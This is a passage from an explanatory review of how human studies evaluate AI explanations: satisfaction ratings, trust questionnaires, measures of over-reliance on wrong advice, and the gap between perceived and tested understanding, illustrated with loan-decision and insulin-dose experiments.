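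Satisfaction ratings can even favour the less useful form of explanation. In the study of business-process predictions, participants were more satisfied with rules but performed better with counterfactuals.

### When a rating is worth having

Satisfaction still matters, because people have to be willing to read an explanation before it can help them. A loan officer who finds the decision table tedious may close it, even if officers scored well with it in a laboratory. An applicant who finds the bank's letter evasive may complain or go elsewhere. A bank cares about these outcomes, and the obvious way to anticipate them is to ask people. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, a satisfying explanation helps people form a correct picture of the system, and they never proposed satisfaction as a substitute for understanding.

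Ratings also work well for finding faults that users can see for themselves. Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues asked people in Canada about their sleep, work and social life, and a model predicted each person's well-being from the answers. Some people saw the five most influential factors as numbers, as text, as a chart or with movable sliders. Others learned only which quarter of the population their score fell into, and a control group saw the score alone. On the five-point satisfaction scale, the four model-based explanations scored 0.78 to 0.92 points above the control group. The population comparison scored only 0.22 points above it, a difference that was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

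People had noticed that a ranking doesn't explain a score, and a designer can use a rating scale to find that kind of fault and then fix it. Ratings of the four proper explanations did not differ significantly from one another, though each had more than 200 raters. Without a comprehension test, nobody knows whether one of them taught people more. The comparison with the control group is also less impressive than it looks, because those people had to rate "this explanation" when they had not received one. Shymanski and colleagues did not ask their control group such questions.

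People also notice when an explanation is the wrong length. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios. They mostly considered the satisfying ones about right in complexity, and more often considered the unsatisfying ones much too simple or much too complex. A comprehension test would not show that people found an explanation too simple if they could still answer the questions.

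Researchers have to ask at the right moment and about the right thing. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust in AI* (2021) describes an experiment in which 80 people followed a simulated diagnosis by an AI system over several weeks. Those who received explanations of particular decisions were more satisfied than the control group, but those who received only a general explanation at the start were not. People seem to rate what they are seeing at the time, so a full decision set that they read once at the beginning may hardly affect their later ratings, even if they still use what they learned from it.

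Satisfaction ratings also depend on things other than the explanation. In the well-being study, a well-being score 40 points higher went with a satisfaction rating about 0.28 points higher, a larger difference than the estimated effect of the comparison with the population. The quality of the system can matter even more. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (2023), average satisfaction was 74.1 with a highly reliable system and 38.7 with an unreliable one. Making the system's behaviour easier to follow raised average satisfaction only from 55.3 to 59.6, and only the unreliable system benefited. If a bank tested its old rules on one network and its new rules on a better one, it could easily mistake satisfaction with the better network for satisfaction with the new rules.

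Experts may give more useful ratings than laypeople because they can notice what is missing, and Shymanski and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests this. For example, a loan officer might notice that a rule covers only a handful of applicants, while Ana could only say whether the letter made sense to her. In Abarca and colleagues' study, ten machine-learning experts were more critical than ten novices, especially of the explanations' completeness and detail. However, the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.082), and more critical ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. To show that experts' ratings are better, researchers would have to ask experts and novices to rate explanations whose quality they had already established, for example by measuring how well other people predicted the system's output with them.

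Adding a test of understanding to a rating study need not take much work. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale to compare two ways of explaining how confident an AI system was. They also showed participants the details of three employees and asked which one the system would be most confident about. The control group did the prediction task but skipped the satisfaction scale. With both results, a designer can distinguish rules that people understand but dislike, which may only need a better layout, from rules that people like but can't use to predict what the system will do.

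## Trust, reliance and wrong advice

A loan officer may like the rules that explain a network's recommendations and do well on a test about them, but she still has to decide whether to accept each recommendation. Some will be wrong, and the explanation may help her notice those or make her more willing to accept every recommendation. Her stated trust in the network could rise in either case, so it can't show which has happened.

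### Trust as an attitude

Most studies of trust in AI use a definition that Lee and See proposed in 2004 for automation in general. They define trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, which may not match their trust. An officer with 50 files to finish may accept the network's recommendations although she distrusts it, and a colleague who trusts it may recheck every refusal because his manager insists.

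Lee and See also introduced the idea of calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how trustworthy the system is. People who trust a system too much tend to follow its bad advice, and people who trust it too little tend to ignore its good advice. By this standard, an explanation that makes people distrust a poor system is successful, but a study that treats higher trust as success would count it as a failure.

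### The main trust questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), who wrote it for automated systems rather than AI. People rate its twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". In the original study, trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues treated them as two ends of one scale. Many later researchers have reversed the five distrust ratings and averaged all twelve into one score.

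*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that is justified. The researchers showed 1,485 Americans two short videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other, where the chatbot said the sky was brown or the car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian. People filled in the questionnaire after each video.

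A model that put trust and distrust on a single scale fitted the answers poorly. It scored 0.157 on a standard measure of misfit that should be below 0.06. A model with separate scales for trust and distrust fitted much better. The two scales had a correlation of −0.70, which means they shared only about half of their variation. Positive emotions were more closely linked to trust than to distrust, and negative emotions were more closely linked to distrust.

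A single score can hide large differences between people. Suppose one officer has never used the network and marks 1 for every statement because she has no grounds for trust or distrust. Another has seen it do very well with salaried applicants and very badly with the self-employed, and marks 7 for every statement. After the reversal, the first officer scores 3.5 and the second 4.5, both close to the middle of the scale. Separate trust and distrust scores would be 1 and 1 for the first officer and 7 and 7 for the second. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two scores separately.

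They also mention another possible explanation for their result. People sometimes misread or skim negative statements, and this alone can make the negative statements in a questionnaire look like a separate scale. The different links to emotions count against that explanation but don't rule it out. The failures in the videos were obvious, so the questionnaire may not detect subtler ones.

Hoffman and colleagues wrote a shorter questionnaire for explainable AI, with eight statements about, for example, confidence, predictability and speed. In 2018 they argued that it was reliable because its statements resembled those in older questionnaires, including the one by Jian and colleagues. This resemblance is weak evidence of reliability, but a single score fitted the answers acceptably when Scharowski and colleagues tested the questionnaire in the same experiment. However, only one of the eight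 statements is negative ("I am wary of the tool"), so the test could hardly have detected a separate distrust scale.

Another statement is that the tool is so reliable that the user can count on it to be correct all the time. An officer who knows that the network is right in two cases out of three should disagree. If an explanation leads her to agree, her trust score rises because she has come to believe something false. Hoffman and colleagues themselves wanted explanations to show people when to mistrust a system as well as when to trust it. They also advised researchers to measure trust repeatedly, since one surprising error can destroy it, but most studies measure it only once, at the end.

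More recently, researchers have moved towards questionnaires for particular uses. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, argue that most existing questionnaires measure how trustworthy a system seems, when they should measure the person's own attitude towards it. A patient may doubt a chatbot's quality and follow its advice anyway. They also doubt that patients can sensibly judge whether a chatbot "behaves in an underhanded manner", an item in the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues.

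Their own questionnaire has ten statements about a specific piece of advice, again with separate scores for trust and distrust. To test it, they gave 385 people in the UK a description of a patient's symptoms. Each person chose between emergency care, a routine appointment and self-care, read advice from an AI system and chose again. Scores on the new questionnaire were more closely related to reliance than scores on general trust questionnaires were, so it is a better predictor of whether people will follow advice. But a questionnaire about attitudes cannot show whether they should follow it.

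### Counting what people do with advice

To answer that question, researchers need cases for which they know both the advice and the right answer. They can then calculate four figures:

- Agreement is the share of all cases in which the person's answer matches the advice.
- Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the person follows.
- Wrongful rejection, which many researchers call under-reliance, is the share of correct advice that the person does not follow.
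- Final accuracy is the share of all cases in which the person's answer is right.

Suppose two loan officers, Farah and Gus, each make yes-or-no decisions on 30 applications. The network's advice is right in 20 cases and wrong in 10. Each officer follows it 24 times. Farah follows all 20 correct pieces of advice and 4 wrong ones. She rejects the other 6 wrong ones, so she is right in 26 cases. Gus follows 15 correct pieces of advice and 9 wrong ones. He rejects only one wrong piece, so he is right in 16 cases.

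| | Farah | Gus |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 24 of 30 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Over-reliance | 4 of 10 (40%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Wrongful rejection | 0 of 20 (0%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Final accuracy | 26 of 30 (87%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |

A study that recorded only agreement would show no difference between them. Gus would have done better by choosing at random which 24 pieces of advice to follow. On average, 16 of them would have been correct, and he would have been right in 18 cases overall.

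If a new explanation persuaded both officers to follow the advice every time, each would be right in 20 cases. Gus would be right in four more cases than before and Farah in six fewer, even though agreement would have risen by the same amount for both. More agreement improves someone's decisions only if most of the advice they had been rejecting was correct.

For yes-or-no cases, the figures are connected by a formula in which *a* is the share of advice that is correct:

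final accuracy = a × (1 − wrongful rejection) + (1 − a) × (1 − over-reliance)

For Farah this is 0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.6, or 0.87. The formula shows why final accuracy can hide over-reliance. If nearly all the advice in a study is correct, following the few wrong pieces lowers participants' accuracy very little, even if a single such mistake would be serious in practice.

None of the four figures shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Gus might have made the same nine mistakes without it. To find out, researchers can ask for a decision before and after the advice, as Kopka and colleagues did, and count how often people switch. However, people who have already committed to an answer may think harder about the advice than they would in everyday work. A control group that gets no advice avoids this problem, although it shows only the average effect of the advice.

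### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

In forward simulation, people predict an AI system's output without receiving advice from it. Researchers have often assumed that explanations that help people make these predictions will also help them make decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* by using the same explanations for both tasks.

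Their participants looked at photographs of 24 meals. The question for each meal was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate, and a simulated AI system answered correctly for 18 of them. Each person saw rule-like explanations for half of the meals and example-like explanations for the other half. The rule-like explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, such as nuts, cream cheese and cake. The example-like explanations showed photographs of four other meals that the AI had identified as similar.

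In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer and could see the explanation and the meal's true fat content. In the second, 65 people saw the AI's answer with an explanation and made their own decision about the meal without knowing its true fat content. Another 19 saw the AI's answer with no explanation, and 18 had no AI. Trust ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Rule-like | Example-like |
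|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: right answers | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust | 3.40 | 3.55 |
| Deciding, AI correct: right answers | 81% | 78% |
| Deciding, AI wrong: right answers | 48% | 63% |
| Deciding with the AI: trust | 3.68 | 3.44 |

When people predicted the AI's answers, they did equally well with examples and with rule-like explanations, but they trusted the AI with examples slightly more and 62% preferred it. When people made decisions with the AI's help, 65% of those who saw both forms trusted the AI with rule-like explanations more, 68% found it more helpful and 63% preferred it. But people followed its wrong answers 52% of the time, compared with 37% for the AI with examples. Choosing a design by these trust ratings would have meant picking the one with which people caught fewer errors.

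People who saw explanations of either kind trusted the AI more than people who saw only its answers (3.56 against 3.17), and they also made better decisions (74% right against 68%). Trust ratings were therefore a good guide to whether to show explanations, but they were misleading about which kind to show. They may also be easy to manipulate. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations hid the bias.

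The difference in over-reliance hardly affected overall accuracy. With the formula above and 75% correct advice, accuracy comes to about 73% with rule-like explanations and about 74% with examples, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference overall. People who saw explanations did about as well as if they had accepted every answer from the AI, which would have given 75% accuracy, but they made different mistakes.

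The prediction task has a similar weakness. Participants knew the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would be right. They scored 64%, and the explanations seem to have led many of them away from this simple strategy.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because the tasks require different amounts of attention. People who have to predict an AI's answer must study the explanation, whereas people deciding about a meal can skip it and accept the answer. In the first experiment, participants found the rule-like explanations more demanding. If that was also true in the second, people may have avoided the effort by trusting the AI. In a follow-up, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay attention. Eight preferred the examples, as most people had in the prediction task, which fits this account.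 But the second experiment did not measure mental effort, so the account remains a guess.

Other differences may have contributed. The two experiments had different participants, and only one of them revealed the true fat content. The rule-like explanations were lists of ingredients with no "if" or "then", so readers had to supply the rule themselves, for instance that nuts are high in fat. They were also text, while the examples were photographs. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error that is easy to spot when pictures of fries appear beside the churros. The examples may therefore have helped partly because they were pictures, an advantage that examples from a table of loan data would not have. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got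 the same main results.

### When understanding is the goal

These results count against using prediction tests as a substitute for decision tests. Prediction tests still have a use, because some people who read explanations have no advice to follow. An auditor who examines the bank's network, for example, wants to know what it does with applicants of various kinds and whether that is allowed. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, define accountability as the ability to determine whether a decision met specific standards. For someone who reads an explanation for that purpose, the actual task is to work out how the system behaves.

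Ana is in a similar position. The bank has already refused her, so measures of reliance don't apply to her. To contest the decision, she has to know that the missed payments caused it, check whether the bank counted them correctly and judge whether the bank may use the rule. A comprehension test with verification and counterfactual questions comes close to what she needs to do.

However, an auditor who reads carefully because a test requires it may skim in a normal working week, as the people deciding about meals seem to have done. She may also approve a network that breaks the law if the rules describe it wrongly. A more convincing test would give auditors several systems, some of which violate a lending standard, and count the violations they find and the false alarms they raise. These counts correspond to accuracy on wrong and correct advice, so Buçinca and colleagues' main lesson, that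 researchers should test people on the errors they are supposed to catch, applies here too.

### Four kinds of explanation for loan decisions

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment that used real if-then rules and a real machine-learning model. The 288 participants decided whether to approve loan applications with eleven attributes each. One group of 48 had no AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its general accuracy, which was 83%. Four more groups saw all this and one kind of explanation:

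- Rule-based explanations were anchors in the form of a table, with one condition per row and figures for precision and coverage.
- Example-based explanations showed the three most similar past applications and what the AI had predicted for them.
- Feature-based explanations were bar charts of how much each attribute counted for or against the AI's recommendation.
- Counterfactual explanations showed three altered versions of the application for which the AI would have decided differently.

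After eight practice applications with feedback, everyone decided eight more without feedback and earned a small bonus for each right answer. The researchers measured reliance as agreement with the AI. They deliberately included more errors than the AI usually made, so its advice was right in five of the eight cases. Among the people who received advice, the share who followed it was:

| AI's confidence | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
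|---|---|---|
| High | 90.4%, 85.4% | 85.4%, 72.9% |
| Low | 71.2%, 56.2%, 44.2% | 72.1% |

On average, people followed correct advice 69% of the time and wrong advice 77% of the time. Their decisions were right in 52% of cases, but they would have been right in 62.5% if they had accepted all the advice.

People were guided by the AI's stated confidence. They followed about 84% of the high-confidence advice and 61% of the low-confidence advice, and they found the decisions easier when confidence was high. This worked against them in these cases, because only two of the four high-confidence recommendations were correct, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. They would have done better with a system whose confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. The 52% is therefore partly due to how the researchers chose the cases, but it does show that people will follow a confident system's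 advice even when it is wrong.

No type of explanation improved the accuracy of decisions at the threshold of *p* < 0.01, which the researchers had set to allow for multiple tests. They had expected feature-based explanations to lead to the most accurate decisions. Counterfactuals came closest to the threshold (*p* = 0.015), with odds of a correct decision about one and a half times the baseline. Rules had no detectable effect on accuracy. The researchers write in the abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but this result missed their threshold and is better treated as a reason for another experiment.

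In a follow-up analysis, counterfactuals seem to have more than doubled the odds of a right decision when the advice was wrong, but made almost no difference when it was correct. This reading assumes that the statistical model used wrong advice as its reference point, which fits the published figures. The researchers write that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct advice. The figures suggest instead that counterfactuals helped people to reject wrong advice, which is what an explanation should do for someone like Gus. A plausible reason is that seeing three altered applications prompts people to ask whether the changes make sense. If a trivial change would turn a refusal into an approval, the refusal looks doubtful.

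People found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature-based explanations, so the ratings and the decisions conflicted here too. A rule may give people less reason to doubt the advice, because it presents conditions that the applicant meets and a result that follows from them, and this can look just as orderly when the result is wrong. With 48 people per group and eight decisions each, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of rules in either direction. In an experiment on insulin doses, rules did make people follow the advice more often, including when it was wrong.

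### People who enjoy thinking

If careful reading protects people from wrong advice, those who like mental effort should do better. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition. The loan experiment measured it with six statements, such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems", and split participants at the median into high and low groups. The researchers expected the high group to make more accurate decisions with explanations and to find the explanations easier. They expected the low group to rely on the AI's recommendation and leave the explanation until last.

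None of this happened. Among the 192 people who saw explanations, the two groups hardly differed in accuracy (*p* = 0.78) or in how difficult they found the task (*p* = 0.47). Both groups said the applicant's details had mattered most to their decisions, then the explanation, then the information about the AI. The accuracy estimate is fairly precise. If the low group was right about half the time, the high group's true accuracy was probably within five or six percentage points of that.

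In an earlier nutrition experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), by contrast, people with a high need for cognition generally performed better. The loan researchers suggest that the trait did not matter in their study because the task was too hard, with eleven attributes and an unfamiliar subject. The choice of cases may be another reason. The AI's most confident recommendations were wrong half the time, and even participants who enjoyed thinking had little chance of working that out. Dividing people at the median also treats someone just above it like someone at the very top, which makes a real relationship harder to detect.

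## Perceived understanding compared with test results

People also give less attention to an explanation once they think they understand it. A loan officer who believes she knows how the bank's network works will stop studying its rules, and she may not ask for help with an unusual application. If she is mistaken, she would be better off knowing it. Researchers therefore compare perceived understanding with the results of comprehension tests. They do this in several ways, each suited to a different question.

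### Ways to measure the gap

Researchers usually correlate ratings with scores, checking whether people who rate their understanding of the system higher also score higher on a test. This shows whether ratings can identify the people who need more help, but not whether people overrate themselves. Suppose four loan officers take a 20-question test and estimate that they got 12, 14, 16 and 18 questions right, but they score 7, 9, 11 and 13. The correlation is perfect, although each officer overestimates by five. Four other officers estimate 9, 9, 11 and 11 and score 9, 11, 9 and 11. Their estimates are right on average, but the correlation is zero.

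Most studies ask for a rating on a scale such as 1 to 7, which makes even this comparison impossible, because nobody can subtract a score of 60% from a rating of 5. Random error is another problem. It pulls correlations towards zero, by an amount that depends on the reliability of the two measures, meaning the share of their variation that is not random:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the test)

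If the rating has a reliability of 0.9 and the test 0.5, a true correlation of 0.60 between them will be measured as about 0.40. A short or very hard test can therefore make ratings look less informative than they are.

Sorting people by score causes a different error. If ratings were unrelated to scores, every score group would have the same average rating, so the weakest group would seem to overrate itself and the strongest to underrate itself. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, this statistical effect, called regression to the mean, explains part of the Dunning-Kruger effect (the finding that most non-experts overestimate their skills), though researchers disagree about how much.

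Researchers can also ask people how sure they are of each answer. If people reply in percentages, their confidence can be compared directly with their accuracy. An officer who is 90% sure of each of ten predictions should get about nine right, so if she gets six right, she is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Unlike a single rating of the whole system, ratings of each answer also show whether she can tell which of her answers are likely to be wrong. If her prediction about Ben is wrong but she was less sure of it than of her correct prediction about Cara, she at least knows which file to check again.

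How overconfident people look depends on the questions, though. Ben fits two refusal rules, so people who notice only one may be confident but wrong about what would have got him the loan. A test made up of such cases would make almost everyone look overconfident. Many studies also ask people to rate their confidence from "very unconfident" to "very confident". These ratings can show that one group is more confident than another, but not that either is overconfident.

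Researchers can also ask people to rate their understanding both before and after a test. The two ratings use the same scale, so they can be compared directly. A drop suggests that people first rated themselves too highly by their own standards. But the second rating may be wrong too, and ratings can drop for reasons that have little to do with the test.

### Insulin advice explained by rules or examples

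Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared ratings with test results for if-then rules. They invented a system that advised people with type 1 diabetes to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual before a meal. Participants did not have diabetes but imagined that they did. Each of the two experiments had 45 participants in three groups of 15.

One group saw rule-based explanations, which gave the threshold at which the advice would have changed, such as a temperature above 30 degrees. Another saw example-based explanations, which described a similar past situation where the same advice had proved correct and another where different advice had proved correct. The third group saw only the advice.

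Before the experiments, van der Waa and colleagues drew a causal diagram, with arrows running from each cause to its expected effect. They expected rules mainly to improve understanding, because rules state the thresholds openly, and they expected better understanding to improve decisions. They expected examples mainly to persuade people, because examples show the system being right, and they expected this persuasion to make decisions worse whenever the system was wrong. Drawing the diagram in advance made it clear which results would count against the theory.

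The system's advice depended on six factors:

| Factor | Advised dose | Threshold in experiment 1 | Threshold in experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned alcohol | lower | over 1 unit | over 1 unit |
| Planned exercise | lower | over 17 minutes | over 20 minutes |
| Physical health | lower | diarrhoea and nausea | diarrhoea and nausea |
| Sleep | higher | under 6 hours | under 6 hours |
| Temperature | higher | over 26 °C | over 31 °C |
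| Expected tension | higher | above "a little tense" | above "quite tense" |

Three more factors (water, caffeine and mood) appeared in the descriptions but had no effect.

The first experiment measured understanding. In the learning block, people went through 18 situations, each described by three factors. They saw the system's advice, with an explanation if their group received one, and then chose a dose. Nobody told them to study the explanations or that a test would follow. In the test block, they saw 30 new situations without advice or explanations. For each one, they predicted the advice and named the factor that would decide it. Finally, they rated their understanding of the system by scoring eight statements on a seven-point scale.

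People who had seen rules were better at naming the decisive factor than people in either of the other groups (*p* < 0.001 for both comparisons). Examples made no detectable difference. Even without explanations, people named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three. With the correction for guessing, that means they knew it in about 55% of cases. Much of the system's behaviour evidently matched common sense, so people had less to learn from an explanation.

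Neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions of the advice (*p* = 0.264). This is puzzling, because each factor pushed the dose in only one direction. Someone who knew that alcohol was decisive only had to remember that alcohol meant a lower dose. Perhaps people could pick out the factor but had forgotten which way it moved the dose. Or rules may have improved predictions, but by too little to detect with groups of 15.

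The published statistics for this comparison contain a mistake. Van der Waa and colleagues print the same *F* value, 14.816, for naming the factor and for predicting the advice. Researchers use *F* to compare several group averages, and a larger value means that the groups differ more. With groups of this size, an *F* of 14.816 gives a *p*-value far below 0.001, but the *p*-value printed for predicting the advice is 0.264, which would need an *F* of about 1.4. The *F* value was presumably copied from one result to the other. The conclusion that predictions did not improve therefore depends on the *p*-value, rather than the *F* value, being correct, which fits how the paper discusses the result.

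Perceived understanding was significantly higher among people who saw rules than among those who saw the system's advice with no explanation (*p* = 0.001). In their discussion, van der Waa and colleagues also say that it was higher with rules than with examples, but that difference was not significant at their threshold of 0.05 (*p* = 0.072). The experiment therefore leaves open whether examples make people feel they understand the system nearly as well as rules do.

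### What a correlation of zero leaves open

Across all participants, perceived understanding had a correlation of −0.007 with correct predictions and 0.192 with naming the factor. Neither was significant. The first figure looks like proof that the ratings were worthless, but a correlation from 45 people is imprecise. To find its margin of error, researchers first convert the correlation *r* to a value *z* whose error is easier to calculate:

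z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

The standard error of *z* is 1 ÷ √(n − 3), which is 0.154 for 45 people. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.29. (It would be slightly wider if a few outliers were left out, as the published *p*-values suggest.)

The data rule out a strong relationship but are compatible with a weak one in either direction. At the upper limit of 0.29, ratings and predictions would share about 8% of their variation. The true relationship could be somewhat stronger, because random measurement error lowers the observed correlation. The ratings were very consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.904, but no such figure is available for the prediction test. If the test's reliability were only 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.29 would correspond to a true one of about 0.43. Even that would be too weak for a trainer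 to rely on the ratings to decide which loan officers need more practice.

In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, participants saw their error after every question, and those who did better on the test were more satisfied with their practice. Participants in the insulin experiment never learned whether their predictions were right. We would expect these different results if people judge their understanding largely by the marks they get, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show whether they do.

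Within the three groups, the correlations between perceived understanding and success at naming the factor were −0.124 with rules, 0.057 with examples and −0.394 with no explanation. None was significant, but two were negative, although the overall correlation was positive. This can happen because people given rules were higher on both measures than people given no explanation, which links the measures across groups even if they are unrelated within each group. The ratings would therefore have helped a designer choose between forms of explanation, but would not have helped a trainer find the people who had understood least.

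Newer studies of other kinds of explanation also find weak links between people's ratings and their test results. In the 2026 experiment by Baer and colleagues, each group saw heatmaps that overlapped with the stretch that mattered by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Correlations between people's ratings of the explanations and their prediction scores were 0.28 to 0.43 in the group with full overlap, and mostly near zero in the other groups.

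That does not necessarily mean that people became worse at judging themselves. On 20 questions, luck alone gives guessers' scores a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 11 percentage points. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, the standard deviations were 13.1 and 12.5 points, so luck, which a rating can't predict, could account for roughly three-quarters and four-fifths of the variation. The near-zero correlations in the group with 85% overlap are stronger evidence that people judged themselves poorly, because some people in that group did predict well and luck could explain less than half of the variation.

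With full overlap, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% still agreed, although the average test scores were 54.4% and 52.5%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and nobody scored more than 75%. People could also overestimate how well they understand the bank's network if they see rules from a surrogate that misdescribes it.

Two methods can also receive equal ratings even when people perform better with one of them. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested explanations of software agents that learn by trial and error. People had to work out an agent's goal from the explanation, and they rated their confidence, how easy the task was and how well the explanation helped them understand. Accuracy with two of the methods differed by about 20 percentage points even among people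 who gave them the same rating.

### When the advice is sometimes wrong

The second insulin experiment tested the rest of the causal diagram, with 45 new participants. This time the system was right in only two-thirds of cases. The thresholds from the first experiment still determined the correct dose, but the system used slightly different values for some of them. At 28 degrees, for example, the correct dose was higher because of the heat, but the system didn't adjust for heat unless the temperature was above 31.

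In the learning block, people saw the advice in 18 situations, chose a dose each time, and were then told whether their choice was correct, so they could learn that the system made mistakes and roughly when. In the test block, they chose doses in 30 more situations with the advice and any explanation in view. Van der Waa and colleagues counted how often people followed the advice and how often they chose the correct dose.

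Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often than the advice alone did. The difference was clear for examples (*p* < 0.001) but only just significant for rules (*p* = 0.049). The result for rules is also fragile, because van der Waa and colleagues excluded one person in that group who had followed the advice only a third of the time, and they note that this changed the outcome. Examples were not significantly more persuasive than rules (*p* = 0.068), although they had expected a large difference.

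Neither explanation significantly improved decisions (*p* = 0.192). People agreed with the advice more often but their accuracy improved little, which means that they also followed more of the wrong advice. Van der Waa and colleagues interpret the result this way, although they did not report over-reliance separately.

People also rated how well they could tell when the system was right. These ratings did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.069), and their correlation with the number of correct decisions was 0.146, with a 95% interval from about −0.16 to 0.43. On average, people thought the system was right 74.8% of the time, but the actual figure was 66.7%. The average estimate was almost the same (75.2%) in the first experiment, where the system was always right and nobody got feedback. People seem to have started with a general idea of how reliable such systems are, and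 to have changed it little after seeing six errors in 18 during the learning block.

The two experiments had different participants, so nobody knows whether the people who understood the system best were also the best at rejecting wrong advice. To test this link, the central one in the diagram, researchers would have to give the same people both a comprehension test and decisions to make.

Participants had some idea why the explanations had not helped more. Several said these were hard to apply to new situations and wanted to know the reason behind a rule, such as why heat should change the dose. A threshold for one situation is little help in the next if a different factor decides the outcome. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found something similar for counterfactual explanations that gave a range of values instead of a single value, much like the conditions of a rule. These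 explanations improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation, but the types of explanation did not differ in how well people could later imitate the AI.

The increase in perceived understanding is easier to reproduce than an increase in tested understanding. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of a system that recommended how to cook eggs, people's average agreement that they understood the system rose from 3.12 without explanations to 3.70 with them. The format of the explanations made no difference. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model increased both perceived understanding and perceived trust. Given the insulin experiments, such results alone are weak evidence that people could predict what the system will do.

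### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists studied the same kind of overestimate long before explainable AI. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand how something works in more detail than they do, until they have to explain it or use what they know.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a procedure in which participants first learned to use a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings.

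The effect was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), stories (such as film plots) or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so a general tendency to boast does not fully explain it. People who try to name a capital find out at once whether they know it, and a recipe has a clear last step. It is harder to tell when an explanation of a mechanism is complete, because a mechanism's parts have parts of their own. Someone who can name the visible parts of a zipper may think they know how those parts work together.

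The wording of the question can also cause error. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean "How do I use it?" to someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker. Likewise, a loan officer who agrees that she understands how the network works may mean that she knows where to find its recommendation and what to do with it. Her rating would be accurate in that sense, but it would look inflated compared with her score on a comprehension test.

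People may also confuse having access to information with knowing it. When the rules stay on the screen, an officer can rate her understanding highly because she could look up any threshold, then do badly on a test that hides the rules. The rating and the test should therefore refer to the same situation, either with the rules available or without them.

### Ratings before and after a test

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted the procedure to AI explanations. Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowdworkers took part on their own. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with an AI system's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. The system combined 100 decision trees and used seven attributes. The explanations were feature scores, shown as red or blue shading, for how much each attribute had raised or lowered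 a borrower's estimate. Participants could also load other loan requests or enter an invented borrower to see the result.

Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. A rating of 1 meant knowing which attributes the system used, 4 meant understanding their relative importance, and 7 meant also understanding the effect of particular values and how attributes interacted. After exploring the explanations, participants wrote 50 to 100 words on how the system worked and took a test with eight questions. In six questions, they placed a borrower's estimated risk in one of five ranges, and in the other two, they chose which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Finally, they saw their results next to the system's answers and explanations.

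| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the estimates only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Average perceived understanding fell between the rating people gave after exploring the explanations and their final rating, by 0.87 points with a moderator and 1.11 points without one. Both drops are about four-fifths of the standard deviation of the earlier rating, which is large for a psychological experiment. Ratings fell by at least one point for 63% of people with a moderator and 72% of those without one. The crowdworkers' final average was lower than their average before they saw any explanations.

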